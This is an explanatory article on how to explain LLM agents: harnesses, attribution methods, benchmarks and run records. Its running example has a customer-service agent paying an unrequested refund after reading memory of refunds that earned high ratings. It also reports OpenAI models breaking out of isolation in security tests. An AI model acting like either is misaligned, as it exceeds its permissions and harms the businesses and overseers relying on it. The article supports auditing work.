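# Explaining LLM agents across their whole workflow

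## What an LLM agent is and what it means to explain one

An LLM agent is a computer system that runs a large language model (LLM), the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in a loop. The model reads text about its task and writes text that ordinary software can carry out as an action. It then reads the result and continues until the task ends or something stops it. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and answer customers. Because an agent acts as well as answers, the people who use, build or check it often want to know why it took a particular action, such as deleting a file or paying out money.

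Research on explainable AI took shape around a simpler case, a system that receives one input and returns one output, such as a credit score or a label for a photograph. *From Features to Actions* (2026) draws a formal line between explaining a predictor of that kind and explaining an agent, whose behaviour unfolds over many observations, reasoning steps and tool calls. (A tool call is a structured request by the model, such as a search or a payment, that the surrounding software carries out.)

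### The loop and its notation

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into perception, memory, reasoning, action and monitoring. The agent works in a loop, and each turn starts with an observation, such as a user's message, a web page or a search result. The software converts the observation into tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. These tokens join the agent's working memory, the task information available to the model at that moment. Working memory is mainly in the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can take in at one step. The model then reasons from this material to a decision. It often writes out its reasoning, but the reasoning can also stay implicit. The decision leads to an action that changes something in the environment, and the environment's response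 becomes a new observation. In monitoring, the agent compares what happened with what it expected and replans if the two differ.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, put this into compact notation. At step t the agent receives an observation o_t. The history available to it is

H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t),

where o_0 is the initial input, such as the standing instructions and the user's request. The agent then produces an action a_t, which it draws from its policy:

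a_t ~ π(· | H_t).

The policy π is the model's rule for choosing an action given a history. It assigns a probability to each possible action, which the dot stands for. The trajectory is the whole run, (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_T, a_T). A trace is the stored record of a trajectory, and it may have gaps.

Later sections rely on three conventions. First, a record that the agent fetches from long-term memory, meaning information stored outside the context window, counts as an observation because it reaches the model from outside, as a search result does. (Aghzal and colleagues use "long-term memory" more broadly, to include what the model's weights retain from training.) Second, the model's written reasoning counts as part of an action. Third, H_t is the full sequence until the software drops or summarises older material, after which it is whatever the context window contains.

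The policy is also probabilistic, so two runs with identical histories can produce different actions. An explanation of a_t can therefore usually show why the action was likely, but seldom that it had to happen.

### A refund nobody asked for

The following example illustrates the notation. It is adapted from one by Qian and colleagues, with some details added. An online shop runs a customer-service agent, and a customer writes to ask about a late parcel.

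| Step | Notation | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | o_0 | The agent receives its standing instructions and the customer's message: the parcel is late, and is there any news of it? |
| 2 | a_0 | The model calls a memory tool to look for similar past cases. |
| 3 | o_1 | The memory tool returns records of earlier cases in which the agent gave a refund and the customer left a high rating. |
| 4 | a_1 | The model calls the carrier's tracking tool. |
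| 5 | o_2 | The carrier's system reports that the parcel is delayed, still on its way, and due in two days. |
| 6 | a_2, first part | The model writes out its reasoning: the parcel is late, the customer is unhappy, and a refund would put things right. |
| 7 | a_2, second part | The model calls the payment tool and refunds the full price. |

Steps 1 to 5 make up H_2, the history behind the final action. A language model produces its text piece by piece, so when it writes the payment request in step 7, its input also includes the reasoning from step 6. No tool failed, no error message appeared, and the customer may even be pleased. But the customer had asked for news of a parcel that was still on its way, and the agent sent money instead.

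Qian and colleagues use the refund example to motivate their method for scoring parts of a history, but it is not among the eight runs on which they tried the method. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They wrote a memory by hand for a customer-service agent running on Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro. One entry recorded a complaint about a delayed package, a refund, and a satisfaction score of 100 out of 100. When a customer then asked only what the exchange policy was, the agent refunded the customer's most recent order in full. This set-up was simpler than the seven steps above, since the memory was in the prompt from the start and the agent had no carrier to consult.

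### Model and harness

Saying that "the agent" issued a refund hides which work the model did and which the software around it did. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output, and an agent as a system that wraps one or more calls to such a function with external interaction. A single question to a chatbot is the degenerate case, with one call and no outside action. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls, stores its memory, and controls when the run may stop. In the refund case, the model produced the text of steps 2, 4, 6 and 7. The harness combined the customer's message with the standing instructions, ran the memory search and the tracking request, copied the results into the context window, and sent the payment.

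The word "harness" is recent in this sense and still loosely defined. *Harness Engineering* (2026) counts everything except the model as harness, and credits the formula "agent = model + harness" to a series of engineering posts from early 2026 by Trivedy at LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. In *What makes a harness a harness*, Macedo (2026) seeks a definition that also rules some systems out, and sets four conditions. A harness must have a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools that let the model perceive and change an environment; active management of what enters and leaves the context window; and at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that works whether or not the model follows instructions. Without the loop, for instance, the system answers once and stops. Macedo also separates this sense from an older one that still causes confusion, in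 which a harness is the test rig that runs a finished system on a set of tasks and grades it.

Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, leave the model's weights and the target environment outside the harness and divide the rest into eight components:

- orchestration and planning
- context and memory
- tool interfaces
- standing instructions and procedures
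- sandboxing, which sets technical boundaries on what the agent's code can reach
- permissions, which fix what the agent may do without asking
- verification and record-keeping
- the runtime, which handles retries, timeouts and checkpoints

This list is useful for explanation because its components can fail separately. If the shop's harness had required a person to approve every refund, the model could have made the same request at step 7 with the same history, but no money would have moved without that approval. Why the model asked for a refund is a question about the model alone, so answering it doesn't fully explain why the refund went out.

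There is decent evidence that the harness makes a large difference. Gertler and colleagues cite SWE-Bench Mobile, a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. On 50 tasks, however, that is one solved task against six, and the comparison did not equalise computing effort. They also cite a firmer result from 169 coding tasks, where one package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 with the same model and tasks.

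Harnesses appear to affect how agents behave as well as how capable they are. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation during internal security tests, and OpenAI afterwards built an evaluation of how readily its models attack systems outside their assignment. Gertler and colleagues report OpenAI's preliminary finding that this tendency can be more than a hundred times lower with the production harness and instructions than in the research set-up. The figure comes from a single evaluation by the developer, and it doesn't separate the effect of the harness from that of the instructions. Even so, an explanation of this behaviour that covered only the model would leave out a great deal.

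The boundary between the model and the harness is somewhat blurry. Developers train models to work with particular harnesses, so some of the harness's conventions end up in the model's weights.

### What counts as an explanation

The two standard terms, "interpretability" and "explainability", have no agreed meanings. Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that computer scientists often use them interchangeably and argues that they should distinguish the two. In his usage, an explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output, and an interpretation gives the output's meaning for a person's purposes. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's software detected an irregular fuel flow,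 and the interpretation is that the driver should go to a mechanic. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, its 2023 guidance on managing AI risk, adopts the same distinction. It uses "transparency" for what happened, "explainability" for how the system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user.

Other writers define these terms differently. Rudin, whose definitions Broniatowski quotes, keeps "interpretable" for models that people have deliberately constrained to a useful or well-understood form, and "explainable" for black boxes paired with a second model that explains them. Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's mechanism, the computations inside it, so it would count as explainability under NIST's definitions.

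For agents, a simple distinction between interpretability and explainability is enough. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a system works. Explainability is the degree to which a person can get an account of why it behaved as it did in a given case, and an explanation is such an account. Aghzal and colleagues also include producing insights that can improve the agent's performance in what it means to explain. That is a reasonable goal, but it is better to treat it separately from whether the account is true, because a correct account may not suggest any repair.

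A faithful explanation names the factors that actually produced the behaviour, while a plausible one convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. Plausibility is easier to achieve, and an explanation can have either quality without the other. Broniatowski reproduces a well-known case in which an image classifier labelled a husky as a wolf. People asked to guess why would probably say the animal's face, but an analysis of which parts of the image mattered pointed to the snow in the background. If the analysis is right, the face explanation is plausible but unfaithful. The snow explanation sounds odd, but it is the one that would help someone repair the classifier.

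Regulators also make this distinction. Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge ‘Explainable AI’* (2020) reports that NIST's draft principles asked for explanations that users can understand and, as a separate requirement, for explanations that correctly reflect the system's process. US credit rules, which Broniatowski quotes, require a lender who turns someone down to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The explanation must therefore be faithful, and even a clear letter citing low income would break the rule if income had played no part in the decision.

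The distinction matters especially for language models because they write persuasive prose so easily. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) warns that a model's fluent rationale may not reflect the computation that produced its output. Step 6 of the refund case is one such rationale. It plausibly attributes the refund to a late parcel and an unhappy customer, but rereading step 6 cannot show whether those factors led to it.

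### Why this action and not that one

"Why did it do that?" is usually several questions in one. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) quotes the psychologist Hilton: "Every *why* question thus has an implicit *rather than* built into it." Such questions are contrastive, meaning they ask why one thing happened instead of a particular alternative. In the paper's example, a vehicle drove down road A, and asking why means asking why it took road A instead of another route. Answering requires working out what would have happened on the other route. If the trip would have taken longer, then saving time explains the choice.

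The choice of contrast determines which facts are relevant. One can ask why, at step 7, the agent issued a refund rather than pass on the carrier's news, why it refunded the full price rather than part of it, or why it acted at once rather than ask the customer first. An answer to one of these questions may not answer the others. If a is the action taken and a′ the alternative, the question is what in H_t, the model or the harness made the agent more likely to take a than a′. If a question states no alternative, the explainer has to pick one, and a poor choice can lead to an answer that is true but doesn't address what the person wanted to know.

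Such questions are easier to answer for older kinds of agent. In a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, programmers write out the goals and beliefs explicitly. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) can therefore define an explanation as a set of time-stamped factors (desires, beliefs or valuings) that account for an action relative to a recorded sequence of actions. If the action is not in the record, the right reply to "why did you do X?" is "I didn't". For an agent that fetches coffee, the method leaves out "I want to get coffee" because the more specific "I want to get office coffee" is more informative. The explanation can also include the conditions that ruled out any other options the agent had. An LLM agent has no such list of goals and beliefs. Its policy is a large neural network, and the alternatives it passed over appear in the trajectory only if the model happened to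 write them down.

People also have different contrasts in mind when they ask for an explanation. The customer in the refund case wants to know why they received a refund instead of an update, and probably whether the parcel is still coming. Two sentences would be enough to answer both questions. A developer wants to know why the model called the payment tool at step 7 rather than writing a message, given what it had read at steps 3 and 5, and which part of the system to change. They need the exact text in the context window and the exact results of each tool call. An auditor is more likely to ask why the system allowed a refund that the customer had not requested and no person had approved, and how many other refunds went the same way. Answering the second question requires more than one trajectory.

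Standards bodies accept that explanations should vary with their audience. NIST advises fitting descriptions to a person's role, knowledge and skill, and ISO (2025) frames its technical specification on explainability around the objectives of different stakeholders, including industry and policy makers. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) proposes that an explanation of an agent must fit the user's understanding, serve the decision at hand and trace the reasoning faithfully, and that none of these is sufficient alone. The third requirement limits the other two, so the customer's two sentences can leave out nearly everything in the developer's account but cannot give a different cause.

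## Why whole agents are hard to explain and have been little studied

The best-known explanation methods were built for single predictions and are hard to apply at several points in the refund case. Some of the difficulties are technical and would remain even with unlimited money and access. The rest come from how researchers have divided up the subject and how companies build and test agents.

### Methods for a fixed mapping

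Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, treat a system as a fixed function y = f(x). The input x is a list of features, such as the words of a job advertisement, and the output y is one number, such as the probability that the job is in IT.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which approximates a model f near one input x with a model simple enough to read. LIME makes many altered copies of x, for instance by leaving out some words, and records the output of f for each. It then fits a linear model with few terms to these outputs, and words with large coefficients count as important for that prediction. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that sampling these copies makes the explanation uncertain.

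SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. As *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains, Lundberg and Lee originally took v(S) to be the output one would expect on observing only the features in a set S. If N is the full set of n features, feature i gets the score

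φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

To score feature i, SHAP adds it to every possible set of the other features, measures how much the output changes each time, and takes a weighted average of these changes. The scores and a baseline sum exactly to f(x). Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of additive scores has certain desirable properties. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes the value function v as given, and that the choice of v affects the result.

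Suppose we use SHAP to explain the probability that the agent calls the payment tool at step 7 of the refund case. The features are the five items in H_2: the opening message, the memory search, the records it returned, the tracking request and the carrier's reply. Five features make 32 possible sets, but a tool call needs a customer's message to prompt it, and a result needs a call to produce it. Only 10 sets meet these conditions. The other 22 are histories that could not occur, such as one with a carrier's reply to a request that the agent never made.

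*Interpreting Agentic Systems* objects that SHAP needs a meaningful value for every combination of an agent's components, and some combinations have none. Without perception, for instance, the planner has nothing to work on. The objection is weaker for pieces of text, because a language model gives the payment call some probability after any text. SHAP would still return scores, but they would depend partly on histories that no run could produce.

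A deeper problem is that removing something from an agent's history can change what comes after it. Deleting a word from a job advertisement leaves the other words in place, but an agent without its memory records at step 3 might skip the tracking request or ask the customer a question, and the rest of the run would be different. The explainer can hold the later steps fixed, which measures what the records contributed to the final decision, or let them change, which measures what the records contributed to the whole run. This distinction doesn't arise for a fixed mapping, which has only one step.

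Additive scores can also hide how causes combine. Suppose that only the memory records and the carrier's report of a delay affect whether the agent issues a refund. SHAP gives each a score of ½ whether the agent needs both or either one is enough. Yet deleting the memory records would prevent the refund in the first case and change nothing in the second. Ordinary classifiers have this problem too, but it is likely to matter more for agents because their steps depend so heavily on one another.

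*From Features to Actions* compares the two settings experimentally. When the researchers perturbed the data for a simple classifier of job advertisements, its feature rankings stayed fairly stable, with a rank correlation of 0.86. The correlation for a small neural network was 0.61. For agents, they took 50 runs of an airline customer-service benchmark and had GPT-5 label each run for six kinds of fault. They then trained a logistic regression to predict success from the labels and applied SHAP to the regression. Departing from the user's intent ranked as the most important fault, followed by losing track of the state of the task, which appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. These scores summarise the runs as a group and can't show which step made a particular run fail. But the experiment never applied SHAP to the agent's own choice of action, so it shows the limits of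 only one use of SHAP.

### Choices without a list of options

A classifier's alternatives are its other labels, whereas the refund agent at step 7 could have written any message or called any available tool with any amount. *From Features to Actions* accepts that SHAP or LIME can be informative at a single step, provided the explainer also knows which actions the agent considered and what state the choice depended on. The explainer also needs a way to combine the explanations of separate steps into an account of the run. The refund trace doesn't list the actions the agent considered, so the explainer has to construct an alternative.

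*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) does this with templates that restate the action without the commitment in question. For the refund, the alternative might be "reply to the customer without paying". *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) compares tokens to explain why a model preferred a wrong token to a better one. The method gave useful signals for some kinds of failure but not for others. In the refund case, the model had already written at step 6 that a refund would put things right. Comparing tokens at the start of the payment call would probably point to that sentence without explaining why the model wrote it.

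A single tool call can also contain several decisions. In an example from Liu and colleagues, an airline agent cancels a reservation. The agent chooses the cancellation tool based on the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, but takes the reservation number from the customer's original request. Asking only which part of the history mattered most to the call does not separate these two decisions.

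It is also unclear at what level to describe the action. Step 7 is at once a string of tokens, a call to the payment tool and a refund. It may also be an attempt to placate a customer, or a repeat of whatever earned a high rating last time. The tool's required format might help explain the call, but not an attempt to placate the customer. People usually care about descriptions in terms of goals, which the trace supports least directly.

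### Causes outside the model, and errors that build up

An explanation of the model alone takes the contents of the context window as given. In the refund case, much of what mattered may have happened before the text entered that window. The memory tool's search determined which records the model read, and a different ranking rule might have returned a case in which the agent only passed on the carrier's news. The records came from earlier conversations, whose traces may no longer exist. *From Models to Systems* (Roth, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues for explanations of the whole system, including the tools it used and how their results influenced its behaviour.

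Production systems can also fail for reasons unrelated to the conversation. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* notes that when an agent serves many users at once, a failure may come from competition for computing resources rather than from a bad decision. If the tracking request had timed out because the shop was busy, the agent might have refunded the customer because it had no tracking information, and nothing in the customer's messages would explain why.

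Errors also accumulate over long runs. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, errors are independent, and one error ruins the run. The chance of completing 100 steps is then 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, so nearly two in three runs fail. To succeed in 90% of runs, the agent would have to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

Under the same assumptions, about 42% of the failed runs contain more than one error, so a failure may not come from a single step. These assumptions are pessimistic, since agents can notice and repair their mistakes. In the airline runs, GPT-5 flagged incorrect tool use in 45% of successful runs and only 32% of failed ones. The samples are small, but they suggest that many such errors are harmless or recoverable. An explainer therefore has to identify which errors affected the outcome, as well as which occurred.

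Errors can also surface long after they occur. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* describes a hypothetical run in which the agent misperceives something, reasons from the mistake two steps later, picks a tool because of it after four steps, and fails after seven. The refund example is similar. The agent receives the records at step 3 and sends the money at step 7, and no step in between looks obviously wrong.

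### What the surveys show

The most direct evidence that explaining agents has been little studied comes from a survey, *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, February 2026). It compares 13 earlier surveys by whether they explicitly focus on explainability, interpretability or agents. Nine focus on explainability, interpretability or both. The other four focus on agents, and none of the 13 combines agents with either of the other topics. The paper describes the two groups as largely non-overlapping and proposes a framework that joins them.

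Other surveys fit the same pattern. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) sorts explanation methods for LLMs by the type of transformer, the network design on which LLMs run. This suits work on models, but it leaves no obvious place for a memory tool or a payment. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025) does cover agents, but it finds that those with explanation features mostly explain patterns in the data they analyse. The ones it describes cannot trace their own decisions.

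However, the comparison by Raza and colleagues supports only a modest conclusion. Thirteen surveys are a small sample, and three of the nine on explanation date from 2017 to 2019, before LLM agents existed, so it means little that those three do not cover them. Surveys also trail the research they cover. Roth and colleagues' report, itself a survey of explainability for agents, appeared on 13 January 2026, a few weeks before Raza and colleagues published theirs. Raza and colleagues' literature search ended in 2025, so they could hardly have included it.

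Raza and colleagues also present commercial figures, which are much weaker evidence of neglect because they may reflect demand but don't measure research. They report that growth in agent deployment will exceed growth in transparency tools about sixfold by 2034, a figure they attribute on their project page to market projections. They add that more than 90% of enterprises report near-term interest in agentic AI, while 15% report having infrastructure for explainable AI.

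Their chart of publication growth is more relevant, showing papers on agentic AI increasing much faster than papers on explainable AI. But a new field can grow quickly from a small base, and keywords are an unreliable way to count papers on this topic. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), for example, "Agentic XAI" means using an LLM to choose and run explanation tools for some other model. In a keyword count, such papers could easily be counted as work on explaining agents.

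Work on model internals is similarly biased towards single inputs. Aghzal and colleagues observe that most successful explanations in mechanistic interpretability come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

### Older agents with explicit goals

Research on explaining agents is much older than LLMs. It began with systems whose reasoning was easier to explain because people had written its rules. Expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s reached conclusions by chaining if-then rules. MYCIN, one such system that advised doctors on infections, could answer "why?" by displaying the rule it was trying to apply.

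Belief-desire-intention agents, introduced in the previous section, offer similar material. *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) attaches a logger to each agent to record changes in its beliefs, goals and intentions. The software then traces an action to the intention behind it, and the intention to a goal. It can describe the same run to developers in terms of the programming language, or to designers in terms of beliefs and goals. A third level, which would describe the run to end users in terms of the application itself, has not been built yet. Explicit rules map low-level events to higher-level ones, which makes it possible to move between levels.

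Researchers have written a lot about explaining agents, and any gap in this research is specific to LLM agents. Yan and colleagues cite Hindriks's 2012 paper *Debugging Is Explaining*, Winikoff's method for debugging agent programs with "why?" questions, and a 2019 systematic review of explainable agents and robots.

Automated planners search for a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), an LLM translates a user's goals into formulas of temporal logic, which can express requirements such as doing one thing before another. Software can then check whether a plan satisfies those goals. If a user asks why the plan doesn't do something else first, the planner can search for a plan that does and compare the two. The LLM also puts the explanations into plain language.

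Reinforcement learners, which learn from rewards through trial and error, are closer to LLM agents because their policies are often opaque neural networks. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) explained agents using only their observed states and actions. The method learned a compact representation of an agent's behaviour, which a language model then turned into prose. People found the results as helpful as explanations from a human expert, which is encouraging but does not show that the explanations accurately described how the agents made decisions.

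Many reinforcement learners at least choose from a fixed list of actions and pursue a reward that their designers specified. Even so, *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) reports that RL explainability research lacks a benchmark that directly compares methods by whether they help someone repair a broken agent.

Yan and colleagues suggest that their framework could extend to LLM agents, with an added layer that describes behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals. For the refund agent, someone would have to infer those beliefs and goals. An inference such as "The agent wanted a high rating" could be wrong, and the agent has no stored goal to check it against.

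### Practical obstacles

Companies often run agents on closed models, which outsiders can reach only through an application programming interface (API). They can send text and read the reply, but they cannot inspect the model's weights or internal computations. Methods that need only inputs and outputs still work, but they can take many model evaluations. On the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built, removing one item of the history at a time took about 41 evaluations per action. At that rate, explaining every action in a 100-action run would take more than 4,000 evaluations, and the number per action rises as the history grows.

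Closed models and cost explain why outsiders know little about commercial agents. They are a weaker explanation for the general lack of research, because researchers can build agents on open models. Aghzal and colleagues, for instance, studied a web agent that ran on a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The lack of ground truth is probably a more serious obstacle. An agent's success can often be checked directly, for example by seeing whether the flight was booked, but no one has a list of the true reasons for its actions. Liu and colleagues' benchmark contains 1,396 questions about why agents acted as they did, with answers that software annotated and people checked. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the answers that both examined. But the benchmark defines a correct answer as one that the visible history supports, and expressly separates this from what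 caused the action inside the model. For example, the reviewers could all agree that the memory records were the basis for a refund, even if the model would have given it without them.

Benchmarks have also given developers little reason to look for explanations. According to *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), existing benchmarks can determine whether a behaviour occurs but do little to explain how earlier steps produced it. *From Features to Actions* makes a similar point about four common evaluation tools, DeepEval, LangSmith, Ragas and Phoenix, which examine plans and tool calls as well as final answers, but mainly to measure performance. Qian and colleagues point out that methods for locating a failure need an explicit error. Benchmarks and these methods could therefore both overlook a refund that pleases the customer and triggers no error message.

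Visible reasoning may have made the problem seem smaller than it is. If an agent writes "the parcel is late and the customer is unhappy" just before paying a refund, that text can look like a full explanation. The previous section gave reasons to doubt this, and *From Features to Actions* adds that such text is especially likely to diverge from the real causes when tool results or memory dominate the decision. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that in sufficiently large models, stated reasoning can be faithful and can affect what the model does, which is a reason not to dismiss the text altogether. No one seems to have measured whether trust in stated reasoning has held back research, so that remains a guess.

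### Relevant work under other names

The claim that whole agents have been little studied looks weaker if we include research that isn't labeled as explanation. Software engineers have long studied debugging and observability, which means recording enough about a running system to see what it is doing. Security researchers trace untrusted data through a program. Others study provenance, the record of where a piece of information came from and what happened to it.

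*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) brings these strands together in a survey of 71 works. Five are older foundational works, and the rest date from 2023 or later, including 24 from 2026. Many of the connections between fields are hard to see because each field has its own vocabulary. A retrieved passage is called "evidence" in attribution research, "context" in retrieval research, and a "taint source" in security research. The memory records at step 3 of the refund case could go by any of these names, so a researcher who searched for only one would miss much of the relevant work.

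The figure of 71 doesn't measure research on explanation either, because the survey includes systems that can be useful without explaining anything, such as those that block unsafe tool calls. Wang and colleagues built their collection by following citations from 15 starting works, and they caution that it is not exhaustive. It still shows that the parts of an agent's workflow have received a fair amount of attention. The review cites 28 works on tool use and 27 on memory, with some overlap.

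Wang and colleagues also note that information can influence a decision without justifying it. In the refund case, the old records may well have led the agent to pay, but they gave it no good reason to refund a customer who had asked only for news. Showing both the influence and the lack of justification would take research that tracks what influenced an action as well as research that checks whether a source supports a claim.

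Researchers have studied how to explain whole agents much less than how to explain their parts. Wang and colleagues catalogued 26 benchmarks and datasets and found none that evaluates the complete chain of provenance. For the refund, that chain would run from the earlier conversation that received a high rating, through the stored record and the search that retrieved it, to the payment. An investigator cannot simply assemble the chain from existing explanations of the parts because, as *Interpreting Agentic Systems* points out, these come in forms that are hard to compare: one method highlights regions of an image, another gives weights to words, and a log lists actions. Someone with all three might still be unable to tell whether a failure began with what the agent saw or with the tool it chose.

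## What a record of a run must contain

To connect the refund to the old conversation behind it, an investigator needs a record that the harness made at the time. Everything the model reads and every action it requests passes through the harness, so the harness can record them. Even a very good record leaves out the model's internal computations and events inside the carrier's systems, because those do not pass through the harness.

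### What the harness can capture

Just before a model call, the harness can save the full text it is about to send, along with the model's name and settings. When the model replies with a tool call, the harness can save the tool's name, the arguments and whether the harness allowed the call. Once the tool finishes, the harness can save the result or error, and any change to memory or files. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) captures model and tool calls with hooks, pieces of code that copy each request and its response. The requests still go to the live model or tool, and the agent's logic stays the same.

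*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a framework for auditing agents, logs both the context the harness assembled and the request it sent to the provider. It tracks each memory from selection, through insertion into the context, to any later change. It also stores both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reports, because the model behind a name can change.

A chat transcript leaves out much of a run. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes an interaction log from a session trace. An interaction log holds only prompts and responses, while a session trace also includes tool calls with their arguments and results, the model's plans, and the configured files and tools that it actually used. A log of the shop's chat window would show a question about a parcel and a reply announcing a refund,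 but not the old refund cases.

The table below lists what an explanation of the refund would need and, for each item, a question that could not be answered reliably without it.

| What to record | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Exact context sent to the model | What had the model read when it asked to pay? |
| Versions of the model, standing instructions and harness | Did the refunds start after an update? |
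| Sampling settings, which control how much chance enters the model's choice of words | Under the same settings, would a refund be typical or a rare accident? |
| Tools on offer, with their descriptions | Could the model have passed the case to a person instead? |
| Arguments, results and errors of each tool call | Did the model request the full price, or did the payment system get the amount wrong? |
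| Memory searches, reads and writes | Where did the old refund cases come from, and why did the search return them? |
| Permissions and human approvals | Why did the harness let the payment through, and did anyone agree to it? |

Some of these items need two entries. For example, *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends storing both the sampling settings the user requested and those the harness sent.

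### Events, inputs and restarts

The most basic useful record is a list of events, such as the agent searching memory at 10:02, calling the carrier at 10:03 and paying a refund at 10:04. This is enough to count refunds or find the ones nobody approved, but it doesn't show what information the model had when it acted.

A stronger record lets someone reconstruct the model's input at every step. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) released 10,056 such records of sessions, containing 241,674 model calls. Each call has its complete input and output messages, tool definitions, settings and timestamps, so anyone can send the same request again. The paper found that none of the five other formats it examined kept enough to do this. Its purpose was to test how fast servers handle agents, but explaining an agent's run requires the same content. Recovering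 the exact tokens also requires the tokenizer and the way the harness turned the messages into a single prompt, both of which *AgentReplay* (2026) includes.

The strongest record lets the run restart, so it must contain the state of the agent's surroundings as well as its input. *AgentRewind* (2026) writes one entry for each model or tool call and links it to snapshots of the agent's files before and after. To return to an earlier point, the software reuses the recorded replies instead of calling the model or tools, restores the files, and then makes one real model call. Reusing the replies matters for the refund agent, because repeating its tool calls could pay the customer twice. But snapshots of files can't restore a bank balance or a carrier's database, so an agent that acts on outside systems also needs simulated versions of them.

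A restartable record must also show which steps depended on which. Timestamps can't reliably establish this, because if the agent had searched its memory and contacted the carrier at the same time, the carrier's reply might have arrived second without depending on the search. *AgentReplay* therefore takes dependencies from the software that runs the agent. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* infers them from content and timing, a method that is easier to add later but can be wrong.

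Even a complete record doesn't guarantee that the agent will do the same thing again. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), hosted models can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove chance. Rounding depends on the order of arithmetic operations, which can change with the number of requests a server handles together. The paper's method therefore stores each model output and reports how often a replay produces the same action. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed replayed exactly.

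*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that a business process can be traceable without being repeatable, provided the record links the starting state, the material used, the check on the result and the state that followed. Such a record would probably satisfy an auditor who wants to know how the refund got through. A developer who wants to restart the run to test what caused the refund needs a more complete record.

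### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph makes it easier to see where a piece of information came from than an ordered list of calls does. Its points are items and events, joined by labelled arrows. The usual vocabulary is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, published in 2013. In PROV, an *entity* is a thing, such as a message or a stored record. An *activity* is something that happens, such as a search or a model call. An *agent* is the person, organisation or program responsible for an activity.

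*PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends PROV with types for AI agents, their tools and individual model calls, so that a user can trace a decision back through prompts and data. The following graph shows the refund using PROV's basic relations. Each arrow points from an item to what it came from, and activities are in parentheses.

```
   earlier conversation
            ↑ wasDerivedFrom
   stored refund cases
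            ↑ wasDerivedFrom
   cases returned (o_1)    customer's message (o_0)    carrier's report (o_2)
            ↑ used                  ↑ used                     ↑ used
            └───────────────── (model call) ───────────────────┘
                                    ↑ wasGeneratedBy
                             payment request
                                    ↑ used
                             (payment tool)
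                                    ↑ wasGeneratedBy
                                 refund
```

The harness can record some of these arrows more reliably than others. It copied the stored cases into the context, so it can record where that text came from. It can link the cases to the earlier conversation only if it saved the conversation's identifier when it wrote the memory. For the model call, it can record that three inputs went in and a payment request came out, but not which input mattered, so an arrow labelled "wasDerivedFrom" from the payment request to the old cases would be a guess.

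Wang and colleagues mark such guesses with a "candidate" link, which means only that a contribution was possible. The graph can show this link when content could have flowed from an item to a claim but the record has no evidence that the item supports or undermines the claim. Wang and colleagues also separate the graph of how a run unfolded from the graph of which evidence supports what. Different runs can produce the same evidence graph, so that graph alone isn't enough to reconstruct a run.

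Capturing provenance doesn't have to slow the agent much. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) describes a system that holds its messages in memory and, in the background, sends them to a database, where a separate service converts them to an extended form of PROV.

### OpenTelemetry

Many developers record agents with OpenTelemetry, an open project that gives software a common format for reporting what it does. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for a call to a model that produces a response or a request for a tool call. Separate conventions cover agents.

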